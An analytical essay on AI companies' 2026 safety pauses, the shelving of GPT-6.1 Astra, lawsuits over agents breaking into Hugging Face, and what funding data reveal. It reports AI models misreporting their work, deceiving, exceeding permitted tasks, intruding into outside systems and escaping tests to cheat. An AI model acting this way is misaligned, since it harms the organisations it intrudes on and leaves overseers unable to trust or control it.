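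OpenAI also said on 28 September that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day, and OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to start. The timing was bad for OpenAI's image, so the company probably wasn't acting only for the sake of appearances.

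Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest example from OpenAI, because the company's own tests found the problem before any customer had the model. But OpenAI gave up less than it first seemed to. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI kept the underlying model for more training, and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. GPT-6.1 had been due in October, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an upgrade, depending on the planned release date.

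OpenAI rated the replacement model critical for cybersecurity, and it is the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up the development of other AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). In response, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters. Anthropic was already selling Claude Fable 5.2 by then, and OpenAI was advertising that the new Astra beat it by 5.5 points on a test of professional work at a twentieth of the cost, as Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra* reports.

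Mark Zuckerberg also claimed in September that Meta had delayed an AI launch over safety concerns, while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay supported his argument by suggesting that companies would be careful without a common rule. It is weaker evidence of how a company under commercial pressure would act, because Meta earns most of its money from advertising and can more easily delay a model than OpenAI or Anthropic can.

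### The lawsuits

Hugging Face indicated that it wouldn't sue OpenAI, and in September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. Tyler Whitmer, who founded the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, then decided that "somebody" should sue. His group sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

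The group relies on a California law against intentionally getting into computers without permission. OpenAI didn't tell its agents to attack Hugging Face, so a court may have to decide whether the agents' intentions count as the company's. The group must also show that it was harmed itself, although nobody hacked it. It says it had to divert staff from other work to explain the incident to regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim has some chance. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

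Even if the group wins, OpenAI might lose little money directly. The group wants an order that stops OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems and makes the company change how it develops AI. Complying could be expensive, but it would cost far less than paying for a catastrophe. Other victims could pose a larger threat, since OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

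Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, before the attack, and later asked for a temporary order to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 in November. It also faces the separate suit accusing AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow down.

### Did investors react?

Economists usually measure investors' reaction to news with an event study, which compares a company's share price on the day with the price expected from movements in the rest of the market. That method doesn't work for most of these decisions. OpenAI has no daily share price, and Anthropic had none until 19 November. Meta has one, but the effect of delaying a single AI model is hard to separate from the effect of news about its advertising.

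The dates of funding rounds offer a cruder test.

| Decision | When it happened | When the company described it | Financing at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | 24 February | February | Round at $380 billion that month |
| Anthropic freezes its training tasks and moves engineers | From April | 31 August | Round at $965 billion in May |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning | After the July attack | 18 August | Preparing to list |
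| Anthropic suspends tests and riskier training | Around August | 31 August | Preparing to list |
| OpenAI stops frontier training | About 20 September to 1 October | Late September, and 23 October for the restart | Seeking $1.4 trillion |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | 28 September | Seeking $1.4 trillion |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 17 November | Round at $1.25 trillion still open |

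Anthropic and OpenAI both made cautious decisions around the time they were raising money. Anthropic stopped most new features shortly before its largest private round, and OpenAI cancelled a model while asking investors for tens of billions of dollars. Both still raised money. But they were growing fast and had plenty of willing buyers, so neither had to choose between pausing and running out of cash.

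OpenAI's price fell from the $1.4 trillion it wanted to $1.25 trillion. The pauses may not explain the $150 billion difference, because technology shares also dropped in the meantime, OpenAI missed its revenue target, and some buyers' estimates of Anthropic's value fell even further. Asianet Newsable reported a "bearish" mood about OpenAI on Stocktwits, a website for small investors, after the company shelved GPT-6.1, but this was based on very few messages, and most of those investors can't buy OpenAI's shares.

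Lost sales are a little easier to estimate. In November OpenAI's revenue was roughly $1 billion a month below its internal target. Caution probably cost the company less than that, since much of the shortfall reportedly came from the weak response to GPT-6.2, the model that OpenAI did release.

The cost could be far larger if reaching AGI first is worth as much as some race models assume. In Gan's baseline, a company that delays alone loses 2.75% of its value a month, so an 11-day pause would cost OpenAI about 1% of its value, or more than $12 billion. OpenAI's managers either thought the pause was worth that much or, more likely, didn't think 11 days would decide the race.

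### Why did they stop?

Most of the pauses would have made sense even for a company that cared only about itself, though concern for other people may also have been a reason. If an agent escapes from a test to find the answers, its score is useless. If an unreliable training environment teaches a model to cheat, the company may have to throw away training it has paid for, as Anthropic did in February.

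Customer trust explains much of the decision on GPT-6.1. Businesses don't want an assistant that misreports its work or does things nobody authorised, and an ordinary software company might have cancelled the product for that reason alone. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, talked about a "trade-off" with safety, but she also complained about how the model "communicates back to the user".

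Fear of liability fits the timing less well. OpenAI began its first pause about two months before the non-profit sued over the attack, and the main victim had no plans to go to court. Managers could still have feared other lawsuits, especially if a second attack followed and a court asked why they had changed nothing. Regulation may have mattered more in September. A Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on "rogue AI" for the week OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, and both companies were taking part in a voluntary federal review of their models.

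Employees were another source of pressure. By August, several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman of the safety non-profit Fathom told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. The wish to keep staff is hard to separate from real concern about safety, because the researchers who might leave are the ones who worry about the danger.

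The restrictions on cyber capabilities are harder to explain by self-interest alone. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and OpenAI limited access to Astra's strongest functions, although customers would presumably have paid for both. Most of the harm from an open release would have fallen on victims of cybercrime. But a major attack using either model might also have led to lawsuits or a ban, and the companies still make money by selling to selected security customers. At most, these cases suggest that the companies gave some weight to harm to strangers, but not how much.

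Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Altman, argued that good pacing means taking "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than waiting for a fixed period. That is a fair way to judge a pause, and it makes the short ones look better. But the company that sets the standard also loses money while it waits.

### Why public cases can't show how often caution lost

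Companies have good reasons to announce a delay for safety, since doing so reassures customers and regulators and explains why a product is late. A manager who overrules a request for more testing has no reason to announce that, and outsiders may never hear about it if nothing goes wrong.

Suppose safety staff at a company ask for ten delays in a year and managers grant three. The company announces all three, and one of the seven refusals leaks. An outsider then knows of four requests and sees that managers granted 75% of them, when they granted only 30% of all ten.

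The companies have disclosed a few small safety lapses themselves. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had dismissed some warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Both admissions came from investigations into serious incidents. Similar mistakes that led to no incident would have been much less likely to come to light.

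The public record also misses some cases in which companies put safety first. Anthropic gave its account of its April freeze in August, months after the freeze had ended, and a company might never disclose a delay because it doesn't want rivals to learn that it has fallen behind. Nobody can therefore assume that companies neglected safety in all the undisclosed cases, or work out how often they put safety first by adjusting the public rate.

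To measure it, an outsider would need a list of every request for a delay, including those that managers refused or that staff withdrew because they expected a refusal. METR may get closer to such a list at Anthropic than anyone has before, because its agreement covers a wide range of records and lets employees share confidential information. But the agreement initially runs for eight weeks and concerns the four break-ins, not the company's release decisions.
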